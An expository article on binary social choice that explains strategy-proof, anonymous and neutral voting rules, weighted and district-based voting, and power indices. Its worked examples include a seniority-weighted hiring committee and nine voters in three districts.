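# Voting power without anonymity: how districts, electoral colleges and seniority weights affect strategy-proof decisions between two options

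## Voting between two options: honest votes, equal voters and the power to decide

A binary decision is a collective choice between two options. Referendums, jury verdicts, elections with two candidates and yes-or-no votes in a committee are all examples. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, treats binary decisions as a special case because majority rule works so well for them. It gives every voter the same influence, favors neither option, and gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly.

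Many institutions depart from plain majority rule. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou (2024) observe in *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* that any system that sorts voters into districts and lets the districts' representatives decide gives up some equality between voters. A presidential election that counts votes block by block does too. Some committees deliberately give extra weight to senior or expert members. Unequal power raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether voters still do best by voting honestly, and how much more one voter's ballot counts than another's.

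### Three properties of a voting rule

Suppose that Kim, Lee and Max must choose between A and B, and that each of them strictly prefers one of the two. A profile is a list of their three votes, so there are 2³ = 8 profiles. A voting rule assigns a winner, A or B, to each profile, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, most of which are absurd.

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preference. A rule that elects A if an odd number of people vote for A, and B otherwise, is not strategy-proof. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) mentions rules of this sort as oddities to exclude. Suppose Kim and Lee prefer A and Max prefers B. If all three vote honestly, A gets two votes and loses. If Kim votes for B instead, A gets one vote and wins. To exploit the rule, Kim has to know how the others will vote. Grossi concedes that this is generally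 unrealistic outside small committees and elections with accurate polls, but he defends the strict definition as a worst-case standard. Under a strategy-proof rule, voters don't need to know how others will vote, because an honest vote does at least as well as a lie whatever the others do.

A rule is anonymous if the result depends only on how many voters chose each option, not on who they were. The rule "Kim decides" is not anonymous. If Kim votes for A while Lee and a third voter vote for B, A wins. If Kim and Lee exchange ballots, A still has one vote, but B wins.

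A rule is neutral if it treats both options alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the result. Suppose A is a change to the club's constitution and needs all three votes to pass. With two votes for A and one for B, B wins. If all three voters switch, B has two votes and still wins, so the rule is not neutral. It favours B, though there may be a good reason for that.

| Rule for three voters | Strategy-proof | Anonymous | Neutral |
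|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |
| A wins with an odd number of votes | no | yes | yes |
| Kim decides | yes | no | yes |
| A needs all three votes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the last three rules lacks exactly one property, so no two of the properties imply the third.

### Why unequal power does not make lying pay

With two options and strict preferences, a voting rule is strategy-proof exactly when a winning option would always still win if one more voter switched to it.

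Suppose first that extra support does hurt somewhere. Then, for some voter and some set of votes by everybody else, A wins if he votes for B and loses if he votes for A (or the same with the letters exchanged). If he prefers A, he gets it only by lying, so the rule is not strategy-proof. Now suppose that some voter, say one who prefers A, can gain by lying. His only possible lie is a vote for B, so A wins if he votes for B and loses if he votes for A. Switching from the lie to the truth therefore adds a vote to A and makes A lose, which means that extra support hurts. Grossi proves the first half for any number of options. The second half requires that there be only two, because with more options a voter has more than one possible lie.

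The argument does not rely on any comparison between voters, so dropping anonymity does not by itself give anyone a reason to lie. Suppose a committee's chair has three votes and each of its four other members has one. If a member prefers A, voting for B can only hurt him, and the same is true of the chair. Even a rule that lets Kim alone decide is strategy-proof, because Kim has no reason to lie and the ballots of Lee and Max have no effect. Strategy-proofness is therefore a weak guarantee, since a voter with no power also cannot gain by lying.

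Basile, Rao and Rao (2024), in *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives*, note that if no single voter in a finite electorate can gain by lying when there are two options, no group can misreport in a way that benefits every member. With strict preferences, this is because members who all gain must want the same option, and each lie takes a vote away from it.

### May's theorem and Moulin's theorem

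When preferences are strict and the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule that is also anonymous and neutral. This result is closely related to a theorem in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, where Kenneth May (1952) proved that majority rule is the only rule that treats voters alike (anonymity), treats the options alike (neutrality) and responds positively to support. May allowed for indifferent voters and tied results, and his third condition requires that a tie become a win for an option if one voter moves towards it. With strict preferences and an odd number of voters, strategy-proofness can replace that condition.

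The proof in this simpler setting starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes matters. Suppose that, against majority rule, B wins when A has two votes and B has one. By neutrality, A then wins when A has one vote and B has two. Raising A's support from one vote to two therefore turns its win into a loss, which the test above forbids. The same reasoning works for any odd number of voters. For an even number, no rule satisfies both anonymity and neutrality unless it allows ties. When the votes split equally, reversing every vote leaves the count unchanged, so anonymity requires the same winner while neutrality requires the other one. A rule can avoid ties by giving up anonymity, as with a chair's casting vote, or neutrality, as with a presumption for the status quo.

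May remarked of anonymity that "a more usual label is equality". Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2018) argue in *Equitable Voting Rules* that voters can have equal roles without anonymity, which requires that the result never change when any two voters swap ballots. Under their weaker condition, a voting rule is equitable if, for any two voters, some relabelling of the electorate moves the first into the second's position and never changes the result.

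Without any condition of equality, the neutral and strategy-proof rules still have a common structure, which Hervé Moulin (1983), in *The Strategy of Social Choice*, identified. A winning coalition is a set of voters who get their way whenever they all vote alike. Moulin's theorem, in the form that Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou give it, concerns lists of coalitions that meet two conditions:

1. No coalition on the list contains another.
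2. A set of voters contains a coalition on the list exactly when it shares at least one member with every coalition on the list.

Given such a list, an option wins if every member of a listed coalition votes for it. The theorem is that a rule is neutral and strategy-proof if and only if it has this form.

The second condition ensures that exactly one option has a listed coalition whose members all vote for it. It implies that any two listed coalitions overlap, so A and B cannot both have such a coalition. One of them always does, because the people who vote for A either share a member with every listed coalition or miss one entirely. In the first case, they contain a listed coalition and A wins. In the second, all members of the missed coalition vote for B and B wins.

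For the other direction, start from any neutral, strategy-proof rule and collect the sets of voters who win when they stand together against everyone else. Neutrality makes it irrelevant which option they support, and it means that of any set and its complement exactly one wins. Strategy-proofness means that a winning set still wins when it grows. The smallest winning sets then form a list that meets both conditions. (Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou show that one can also run every such rule by consulting groups of voters in a fixed order until one group is unanimous.)

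For Kim, Lee and Max there are just four rules of this kind. If Kim alone is a winning coalition, then Lee and Max together are not, and Kim is a dictator. Lee and Max can each be dictator in the same way. If nobody wins alone, then any two of them beat the third, and the rule is majority rule, which is the only anonymous rule of the four.

The list of rules grows very fast with more voters. *Counting Self-Dual Monotone Boolean Functions* (Pawelski and Szepietowski, 2025) gives the numbers. Its title uses the mathematical name for these rules, where "monotone" means that extra support never hurts and "self-dual" means neutral.

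| Voters | Neutral, strategy-proof rules | Different types, ignoring which voter has which role | Anonymous rules among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 81 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 2,646 | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | 1,422,564 | 716 | 1 |

A committee of seven that requires neutrality and honest voting, but not anonymity, thus has more than 1.4 million rules to choose from instead of one. For nine voters the figure is about 4.2 × 10²⁰. Most of these rules distribute power unequally, and many would seem arbitrary to anyone, but no voter can gain by voting dishonestly under any of them.

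### Anonymous rules that favour one option

One can instead keep anonymity and give up neutrality. The result then depends only on the number of votes for A, and extra support never hurts A. The possible rules are therefore the quota rules, under which A wins if at least k voters choose it and B wins otherwise. With n voters, the quota k can be any whole number from 0 (A always wins) to n + 1 (A never wins), which makes n + 2 rules. Basile, Rao and Rao (2020) recall this count from Moulin's book in *Anonymous, non-manipulable, binary social choice*. For the three voters Kim, Lee and Max, there are five rules. Two ignore the votes, and the other three require one, two or three votes for A. Supermajority requirements for constitutional amendments are also quota rules.

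Real voters are sometimes indifferent. If they may report indifference as well as a preference for A or B, the number of anonymous, strategy-proof rules rises from n + 2 to 2ⁿ⁺¹. For eleven voters that is 4,096 rules instead of 13. Basile and colleagues describe each rule by a sequence of quotas. At a quota k, A wins if at least k voters prefer A, and B wins if at least n + 1 − k voters prefer B. When nobody is indifferent, one side always meets its threshold at the first quota, so the rule is an ordinary quota rule. When some voters are indifferent, both sides may fall short, and then the next quota applies. The last quota is either 0, which makes A win, or n + 1, which makes B win.

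Their example has eleven voters and the sequence 5, 2, 12, where B is the status quo and A a change.

- The first quota gives the decision to A if at least five voters prefer it, and to B if at least seven prefer B.
- If neither happens, the second quota gives the decision to A with two supporters, or to B with ten.
- If that fails too, the final quota of 12 leaves B in place.

Suppose three voters want the change (option A), six oppose it (option B) and two are indifferent. The first test doesn't decide the vote, and A wins on the second. If one of the indifferent voters opposed the change instead, B would have seven supporters and win on the first test. So a change can pass even when twice as many voters oppose it as support it, yet no voter can do better by lying.

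*Geometry of Anonymous Binary Social Choices That Are Strategy-Proof* (Basile, Rao and Rao, 2020), a companion paper, shows most clearly where the number 2ⁿ⁺¹ comes from. An anonymous result depends on two counts, the number of voters who prefer A and the number who prefer B. If A wins when everybody is indifferent, A must also win whenever nobody prefers B, because those profiles only add support for A. If B wins when everybody is indifferent, B must likewise win whenever nobody prefers A. Either way, one choice between A and B settles a row of cases, and the remaining cases have the same structure as the problem with one voter fewer. After n + 1 such free choices every case is settled, which gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ rules.

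Some of these rules are hard to defend. Lahiri and Pramanik (2017), in *On Strategy-proof Social Choice between Two Alternatives*, discuss the rule that keeps the status quo unless every voter prefers the change. If one voter is indifferent and all the others want the change, the status quo survives although nobody prefers it. The indifferent voter could help the others by reporting a preference he does not have, but he has no reason of his own to do so. Lahiri and Pramanik still think it is a mistake to exclude every rule with this defect, because a rule without it lets the voters who have a preference decide, even when they are a small part of the electorate.

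### Votes and power

Most institutions that want unequal power assign votes to each voter instead of listing the winning coalitions. In a weighted rule, each voter has a number of votes, and an option wins if its total reaches a fixed quota. If the votes add up to an odd number and the quota is the smallest whole number above half of them, the rule is neutral and always produces a winner. It is also strategy-proof, because a voter who switches to an option raises its total.

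For small electorates weighted rules are all there is. The 81 neutral, strategy-proof rules for five voters fall into seven types, and votes can represent each type:

| Votes of the five voters | Quota | Ways to assign the roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 5 |
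| 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 5 | 30 |

The last four types, in which every voter matters, appear in the OEIS, an online catalogue of integer sequences, under *Number of nonisomorphic self-dual monotone Boolean functions of n variables*. With six voters, it is no longer possible to represent every type by assigning each voter a number of votes. Every voter matters in 23 types, and only 14 of those can be represented this way. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou describe Alan Taylor and William Zwicker's test for whether a rule has such a representation. If exchanging members among a collection of winning coalitions can turn them all into losing ones, no assignment of votes fits the rule, because an exchange leaves the total number of votes unchanged.

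The number of votes people hold is a poor guide to their power. If three people hold 4, 4 and 1 votes and the quota is 5, any two of them can reach the quota and nobody can reach it alone. This is majority rule among three people, so the person with one vote is as powerful as those with four. A voter is pivotal if changing his vote would change the result. If four people hold 2, 2, 2 and 1 votes and the quota is 4, the fourth person would be pivotal only if an option had exactly three votes without him. That can't happen, because the others' votes always add up to an even number. He is therefore a dummy, which means a voter who is never pivotal.

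The two standard measures of power both count how often a voter is pivotal, but with different assumptions about what is equally likely. Banzhaf power is the probability that a voter is pivotal when all others vote by independent fair coin tosses. John Banzhaf introduced it in 1965, though Lionel Penrose had proposed the same idea in 1946. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced the other measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. Here the voters join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and the pivotal voter is the one whose arrival turns it from losing to winning. A voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. The order can represent how enthusiastic the voters are. In Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Shapley–Shubik Model*, voters line up by the gasoline tax they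 favour, from a taxi driver who wants none to a bicycle commuter who wants $100 a gallon.

Both are easy to compute for the committee with a quota of 4, where the chair has three votes and the other four members have one each.

A voter's Banzhaf power is the probability of being pivotal when the other four voters toss coins, which gives 16 equally likely outcomes. The chair is pivotal unless all four ordinary members agree, so his probability is 14/16, or 7/8. An ordinary member is pivotal only when the chair votes against the other three members, which puts three votes on each side. That happens in 2 of the 16 outcomes, a probability of 1/8.

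For the Shapley–Shubik index, the chair is equally likely to arrive in any of five places. If he comes first, he brings three votes and the next arrival completes the quota. If he comes last, the four members have already reached it. He is pivotal in second, third or fourth place, so his index is 3/5. The four members share the remaining 2/5 equally, so each has 1/10.

| | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf power | Banzhaf power as a share of the total | Shapley–Shubik index |
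|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 3 | 43% | 0.875 | 64% | 60% |
| Each other member | 1 | 14% | 0.125 | 9% | 10% |

The chair has three times the votes of an ordinary member, but seven times the power by one measure and six times by the other. The two measures differ only slightly in this committee of five, but *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, a 1979 paper by Pradeep Dubey and Shapley, reports striking differences between them when the number of small voters becomes very large.

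An example with 100 single votes, one bloc of 21 and a quota of 61 shows how this happens. The bloc is pivotal when between 40 and 60 of the single voters choose A. If each single voter decides by coin toss, the number choosing A almost always falls in that range, so the bloc's Banzhaf power is about 0.96. If the voters are instead placed in a random order, the number of single voters ahead of the bloc is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the bloc's Shapley–Shubik index is 21/101, or about 0.21.

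Both figures describe the voting rule and leave out everything known about the voters' opinions, so neither is a forecast. Treating votes as coin tosses is a strong assumption for a large electorate, because it makes near-even splits far more common than they would be if opinions were correlated.

### Manipulation without a lie

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) showed that when three or more options can win, the only strategy-proof rules that always name a single winner are dictatorships. This is because voters then have more than one way to lie. In an example of Grossi's, a voter ranks C first, B second and A last, and sees that the three options are about to tie. A would win because ties are broken alphabetically, but the voter can make B win by pretending to like it best.

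Even with two options, strategy-proofness rules out only false reports by voters who care about this decision alone, and only when the voting rule is fixed. People can influence the result in other ways.

Voters can trade votes across decisions. Suppose Kim badly wants a new road and mildly opposes a new bridge, Lee badly wants the bridge and mildly opposes the road, and Max opposes both. Under majority rule, honest votes defeat each project two to one. If Kim and Lee agree to support each other's project, both projects pass and both voters are better off. Each votes against his own preference on one question and gets a worse result on that question, but he gains more from the project he badly wants. The theorem still holds for each decision taken singly, because the gain comes from trading votes across the two. Where votes count by district, voters in different districts can look for similar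 bargains.

Other manipulations change the rule while every ballot stays honest. Whoever draws district lines determines which votes count together. Bartholdi and colleagues treat this sensitivity to district lines as separate from equity. A rule can give all voters the same role and still benefit whoever draws the districts. Whoever sets the weights can also manipulate the outcome. If the chair of the five-member committee gets two more votes, he holds five of nine, which meets the new quota of 5 and makes him a dictator.

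Somebody has to choose the two options. Suppose Kim ranks three proposals A, B, C, Lee ranks them B, C, A, and Max ranks them C, A, B. By majority, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If only two can go to a vote, the person who picks the pair can make any of the three proposals win, even if everyone votes honestly.

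## A hiring committee that gives senior members more weight

A university department must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Bob. Professors 1 and 2 are full professors, the highest rank, and have four votes each. Professors 3 and 4 are associate professors with two votes each, and professors 5, 6 and 7 are assistant professors with one vote each. A candidate needs eight of the fifteen votes to win. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou use this committee as their main example in the version of their paper that *Games and Economic Behavior* published in 2026.

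Because fifteen is odd, exactly one candidate reaches eight votes, and the rule is neutral. The rule is not anonymous, because Ann wins if her only two supporters are the full professors but loses if they are a full professor and an assistant.

A winning coalition is minimal if it stops winning when any member leaves. This committee has fifteen of them:

| Members | Votes | Number of such coalitions |
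|---|---|---|
| Both full professors | 4 + 4 | 1 |
| One full professor, both associates | 4 + 2 + 2 | 2 |
| One full professor, one associate, two assistants | 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 12 |

Professors 1, 3, 5 and 6 form one of the last twelve coalitions. Every winning coalition includes a full professor, because the other five members together have only seven votes.

As with any weighted rule, no professor can gain by lying. If an assistant professor who prefers Ann votes for Bob, Ann loses the job if an honest vote would have brought her total to exactly eight, and otherwise the result stays the same. A full professor's lie loses her the job if her total would have been eight to eleven.

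### Asking the senior members first

Assessing candidates takes time, and the department often doesn't need everyone's opinion. It could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the two full professors. If they agree, their candidate wins.
2. If they disagree, ask the two associates. If they agree, their candidate wins.
3. If they disagree too, ask professors 5 and 6. If they agree, their candidate wins.
4. Otherwise professor 7 decides.

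This is a sequential unanimity rule, in which the result is decided by the first group in a fixed sequence whose members all agree. The last group is a single voter who belongs to none of the earlier groups.

The procedure always elects the same candidate as the weighted vote. Two full professors who agree have eight votes. If they split, each candidate has four, and two associates who agree bring one candidate to eight. If the associates also split, the score is 6 to 6, and two assistants who agree bring one candidate to eight. If those two split, the score is 7 to 7 and the last assistant casts the deciding vote.

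If every professor were equally likely to prefer either candidate, the department would need to consult 3.6 of the seven on average, and half the time it would stop after two.

Professors can still safely answer honestly when they know what earlier groups said, as long as the members of a pair answer at the same time. Suppose professor 3 prefers Ann. If professor 4 names Ann, an honest answer gives Ann the job at once. If professor 4 names Bob, a lie gives Bob the job. So honesty is at least as good as lying in both cases, whatever the assistants would have said later.

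### From coalitions to a sequence and back

The ranks make it easy to find a sequence for this committee. Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou give an algorithm that finds such a sequence for any neutral, strategy-proof rule from the rule's list of minimal winning coalitions.

The algorithm first picks any voter as the backstop and sets aside all the coalitions that include him. It then looks for a group of at least two voters that is part of a remaining coalition, but not the whole of it, and shares a member with every coalition already set aside. No smaller part of the group may also meet these conditions. The algorithm sets aside the remaining coalitions that contain the group and looks for another. When it can find no more groups, it puts the remaining coalitions at the front of the sequence, followed by the chosen groups in reverse order and then the backstop.

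Making professor 7 the backstop removes eight of the fifteen coalitions. Those eight all include professor 5 or 6, so the algorithm can choose {5, 6}, which removes four more. All twelve removed so far include professor 3 or 4, so it can then choose {3, 4}, which removes two more and leaves only {1, 2}. The sequence is therefore {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7}, as above.

Other choices lead to other sequences for the same rule. With professor 4 as the backstop, one possible sequence is {1, 2}, {3, 5, 7}, {3, 6, 7}, {3, 5, 6}, {4}. With professor 2 as the backstop, the algorithm finds no suitable group and produces a sequence of eight steps.

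To see why the method works, suppose all members of some listed coalition want Ann. The sequence contains either that coalition or a group inside it. Every earlier group shares a member with the coalition, so none can agree on Bob. Ann therefore wins by that step.

A second algorithm turns a sequence into a list of coalitions. When no voter appears in two groups, a candidate can win at a given step only with the support of that step's whole group and at least one member of each earlier group, whose vote keeps that earlier group from agreeing on the rival. For the department, this gives one coalition at the first step, two at the second, four at the third and eight at the last, again fifteen in total. When groups overlap, one person can block several of them, and the algorithm deletes any coalition that contains a smaller one.

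According to the 2024 version of the paper, the first algorithm and Moulin's theorem together imply that every neutral, strategy-proof rule is a sequential unanimity rule. The converse also holds, so a department could write down any sequence of groups that ends with a new person and be sure that the rule was neutral and strategy-proof. If it wrote down a list of coalitions instead, somebody would have to check that the list met Moulin's conditions. The result also covers rules that no assignment of votes can express.

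The sequence from the first algorithm always has fewer steps than the list has coalitions, so in the worst case searching it takes fewer checks than going through the coalitions one by one. The advantage is modest, since Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou acknowledge that there may be cleverer ways to search the list, and they find average search times intractable to compare. In 2024 they did not know whether the algorithm could produce unnecessary steps. By 2026 they had an example with eight voters in which it does, and an extra condition that holds exactly when every step is necessary.

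A department might also want a rule that isn't neutral, such as one that requires ten votes to make any offer at all. Basile and colleagues restate a theorem of Larsson and Svensson that covers such cases. The department specifies which sets of supporters are enough for an offer, and adding members to a sufficient set must leave it sufficient. With strict preferences, the rules defined this way are exactly the strategy-proof rules under which both results are possible.

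### Professors with no preference

If some professors are indifferent, both candidates may fall short of eight votes. Suppose one full professor and one associate want Ann, the other associate and all three assistants want Bob, and the second full professor is indifferent. Ann has six votes and Bob five.

Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou handle this by adding a default rule, which must itself be neutral and strategy-proof and may declare a tie. If a winning coalition agrees on a candidate, that candidate wins. Otherwise the default rule decides, and the choice of default can change the winner. Bob wins by four people to two under a simple headcount, but Ann wins by six to five if the rule compares votes by rank.

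They prove that this two-stage method is neutral and strategy-proof, and that a modified version of each algorithm still works. They do not prove that every neutral, strategy-proof rule has this form when voters may be indifferent, and they know of no description that covers all such rules.

Existing results for indifferent voters mostly concern a different kind of rule. *The structure of two-valued strategy-proof social choice functions with indifference* (2020), for example, deals with rules that no group can manipulate and that always choose one of two options. A neutral rule can't always choose one, because when everyone is indifferent, exchanging the candidates' names leaves the reports unchanged, so the rule has to declare a tie.

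### How much power each rank has

The sequence makes it easy to calculate a professor's Banzhaf power, the probability that his vote changes the result when all the others toss coins. If a full professor votes with the other full professor, their candidate wins. If he votes against him, the remaining five decide, and they are equally likely to choose either candidate, so his vote changes the result half the time. An associate's vote matters only if the full professors split, which has probability 1/2, and the same reasoning then gives another factor of 1/2, so his power is 1/4. An assistant's vote matters only if both senior pairs split, which has probability 1/4. The three assistants then decide by majority, and each is pivotal when the other two disagree, which has probability 1/2, so his power is 1/8. Professor 7 has no more power than professors 5 and 6, even though he breaks the final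 deadlock.

| Rank | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf power | Banzhaf power as a share of the total | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full professor | 4 | 26.7% | 1/2 | 26.7% | 29.0% |
| Associate | 2 | 13.3% | 1/4 | 13.3% | 12.4% |
| Assistant | 1 | 6.7% | 1/8 | 6.7% | 5.7% |

Banzhaf power is exactly proportional to votes here, but this is unusual. With 3, 2 and 2 votes and a quota of 4, all three members have equal power. With 5, 2, 1 and 1 votes and a quota of 5, the member with 5 votes is a dictator.

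A single promotion would end the proportionality in the department. If professor 3 becomes a full professor, the votes are 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the quota rises to 9. Two full professors now need one more vote, which can come from the remaining associate or any assistant. One full professor alone needs all four junior members. The associate therefore has the same power as an assistant despite having twice the votes, and his Banzhaf power falls from 1/4 to 3/32.

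### Weights for better judgment

Every choice of weights with a suitable quota gives a strategy-proof rule, so the department must choose the weights on other grounds. One reason to make them unequal is that some members may be better judges than others.

Suppose all members want to hire the better candidate and differ only in how often they recognise who that is. Member i is right with probability pᵢ, the members' errors are independent, and before the vote each candidate is equally likely to be the better one. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) showed that, under these assumptions, a weighted rule gives the group the best chance of choosing correctly. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* credits the formula for the weights to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and to Grofman, Owen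 and Feld (1983).

To derive it, take any pattern of votes. If Ann is better, the probability of this pattern is the product of pᵢ for everyone who chose Ann and 1 − pᵢ for everyone who chose Bob. If Bob is better, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ change places. The group should hire Ann if the first product is larger. Dividing both products by the same terms turns this into a comparison of odds:

product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over Ann's supporters > product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over Bob's supporters

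Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each member's vote should have the weight log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). With these weights, the rule picks the more probable candidate for every pattern of votes, so no other rule can be right more often.

| Accuracy | Odds of being right | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.39 |
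| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |

A member who is right only half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of what they recommend is usually right.

Suppose three members have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The best member has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have 1.69 together, so the best member should decide alone. That member is right 90% of the time, while a majority vote in which all three count equally is right only 86.8% of the time. The second figure is the sum of the probabilities that all three are right (0.441), that the best and exactly one other are right (0.378), and that only the other two are right (0.049).

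If the best member's accuracy is 0.8, his weight is 1.39 and the other two can outvote him. Any two members then win, so the rule is majority rule. It is right with probability 0.392 + 0.336 + 0.098 = 0.826, compared with 0.80 for the best member alone. The best rule switches from majority to dictatorship when the best member's accuracy reaches about 0.845, where his odds of being right equal the product of the other two members' odds.

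Doubling a professor's weight corresponds to squaring the odds that they are right. If assistants are right 60% of the time, the weights of 4, 2 and 1 fit exactly when associates are right 69% of the time and full professors 84%. The committee then chooses correctly in 90.5% of cases, compared with 87.1% if each professor had one vote. If all seven professors are right 70% of the time, the weights lower the committee's accuracy from 87.4% to 83.4%.

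Independence matters too. Suppose the accuracies do fit the weights, but professor 2 always follows professor 1. The pair then decides every case, so the committee is only as accurate as professor 1, at 84%. Giving everyone one vote would raise accuracy slightly, to 85%, even though one of the seven votes would still be a copy.

A shared aim also changes what an honest vote means, because members report a judgment instead of a preference. Suppose the three members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 again use majority rule. If the two weaker members agree that one will always vote for Ann and the other always for Bob, their votes cancel out and the best member decides. The group's accuracy rises from 0.868 to 0.90, so everyone benefits when two members ignore their own judgment. This doesn't contradict the result that no group can gain by lying when there are two options, because that result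 applies to voters who already know which option they want. Under the best weights, such an agreement couldn't improve accuracy, because the rule already makes the best use of honest votes.

Another argument for weighted rules requires no assumption about who is right. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) call a rule robust if, whatever the probabilities of different preferences, at least one person gets the result they want more than half the time. They prove that the robust rules are exactly the weighted rules without ties. Under such a rule, the members who get the result they want always hold more than half the total weight. The weighted average of how often members get their way is therefore above one half, so at least one member must get their way more than half the time. But giving each person one vote is also a weighted rule, so this is not a reason to give senior members more weight.

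### Weights for higher stakes

Members may also want different things and care about them to different degrees. *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli, 2015) gives the example of an academic department deciding on a job offer. Professors in the candidate's field usually have much more to gain or lose than their colleagues.

Suppose that professor i gains aᵢ on average if A wins when he prefers A, and bᵢ if B wins when he prefers B. To make the total gain as large as possible, the department should choose A when the sum of aᵢ over A's supporters exceeds the sum of bᵢ over B's supporters. Adding bᵢ for each of A's supporters to both sides gives a weighted rule:

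sum of (aᵢ + bᵢ) over A's supporters > sum of bᵢ over all members

If each member's stake is the same for both options, members should have votes in proportion to their stakes, and the option with more than half of the votes should win. The rule is strategy-proof because the weights depend on what is known about the members in advance, not on what they say.

Azrieli defines the "price" of "one person, one vote" as the share of expected benefit that a group loses by using the best anonymous rule instead of the best rule of any kind. Benefit means the winners' gains minus the losers' losses. Suppose three members have stakes of 5, 2 and 2 and are equally likely to prefer either option. The best rule lets the first member decide, with an expected benefit of 5. Majority rule gives 4.5, a loss of 10%, because a quarter of the time two members who gain 4 together outvote one who loses 5. If the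 seven professors had stakes in proportion to their votes, the loss would be about 13%.

The welfare loss from giving members equal votes grows as their stakes become more unequal. Azrieli proves this for groups in which each member has the same stake in both options and all members have the same probability of preferring A. In such groups, the loss is largest when that probability is one half. The loss is small when landslides are likely, because most rules then give the same result.

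If the committee asked members how much they care, and a stronger report made a member's favourite more likely to win, everyone would exaggerate. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) shows that, if preferences are independent and members can't pay each other, a weighted rule produces the largest expected total benefit among all the rules that give members a reason to be honest. It also proves that the weighted rules are exactly the efficient ones in this setting, meaning that no other rule that keeps members honest could help some of them without hurting others, judged when each knows only his own preference.

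If the rule must also be anonymous, asking members how much they stand to gain or lose can help. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, describe a vote on a reform in which two members have high stakes, each almost equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100. A third member almost always gains or loses 1. The best anonymous rule that only counts votes requires unanimity and has an expected benefit of about 2.6. An anonymous rule that uses the reported numbers can reach almost 5, mainly because it also passes the reform when the reports are 10, 10 and −1, which in effect identify the two members with high stakes.

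This rule makes honesty worthwhile only on average. Suppose the third member would lose 1 from the reform but reports a loss of 100. If the other two report gains of 10, her lie blocks the reform. But the rule also passes the reform when all three report losses of 100, so if the other two report such losses, her lie causes it to pass. Each case has a probability of about 1/4, so on average she gains nothing by lying. If she knew the other reports, she could gain by lying, so the rule is not strategy-proof. Azrieli and colleagues note that requiring strategy-proofness would rule out any use of reported intensities. A group that wants a strategy-proof rule that takes stakes into account therefore has to give up anonymity.

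Neither argument justifies giving members more votes for seniority itself. An assistant professor in Ann's field may be the best judge of her work and may be her colleague for thirty years, while a full professor in another field who is about to retire has four times as many votes. If all seven professors have equal stakes, the department's weights reduce the expected benefit by one seventh compared with majority rule. Accuracy is also hard to measure, because a department never finds out how the candidate it rejected would have done. Azrieli measures stakes by willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as on how much people care. He mentions that in ancient Rome the votes of the rich counted for more because they were thought to have more at stake.

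Weights based on the candidate's field would fit both arguments better than weights based on rank. But somebody would have to set them for each hire, and that person could choose weights that favor a particular candidate. Weights fixed by rank are cruder, but nobody can adjust them once the candidates are known.

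## Nine voters in three equal districts

Nine voters must choose between A and B. Voters 1, 2 and 3 live in the first district, 4, 5 and 6 in the second, and 7, 8 and 9 in the third. Each district backs the option that most of its voters prefer, and the option with at least two districts wins. Bartholdi and colleagues open their paper with this example of a two-tier rule and note that France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States all use variations of it.

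The rule is neutral, because if every voter switches sides, every district does too. It is also strategy-proof, since an extra vote for A can win A a district but can never lose it one. But it isn't anonymous. Suppose voters 1 to 5 prefer A and voters 6 to 9 prefer B, and then voters 5 and 9 exchange ballots:

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original votes | A A A | A A B | B B B | A |
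| After the exchange | A A A | A B B | B B A | B |

A has five votes in both rows. In the first row, voter 5's ballot gives A the second district. After the exchange, that vote for A is in the third district, where A loses anyway.

### Equal roles

No voter in this example has a special position, so the rule is equitable. This means that for any two voters, some reassignment of the voters' places puts the first in the second's place without changing the result for any set of ballots.

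Swapping two voters in the same district, such as 1 and 2, never changes the result. Neither does swapping two whole districts, such as the first two, so that voters 1, 2 and 3 change places with 4, 5 and 6. Combining these two kinds of swap can move any voter to any place. Of the 362,880 ways to rearrange nine voters, 1,296 never change the result, whereas anonymity would require that none of them ever do.

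A dictatorship fails the test. If voter 1 decides alone, any relabelling that puts another voter in his place changes the result whenever the two disagree.

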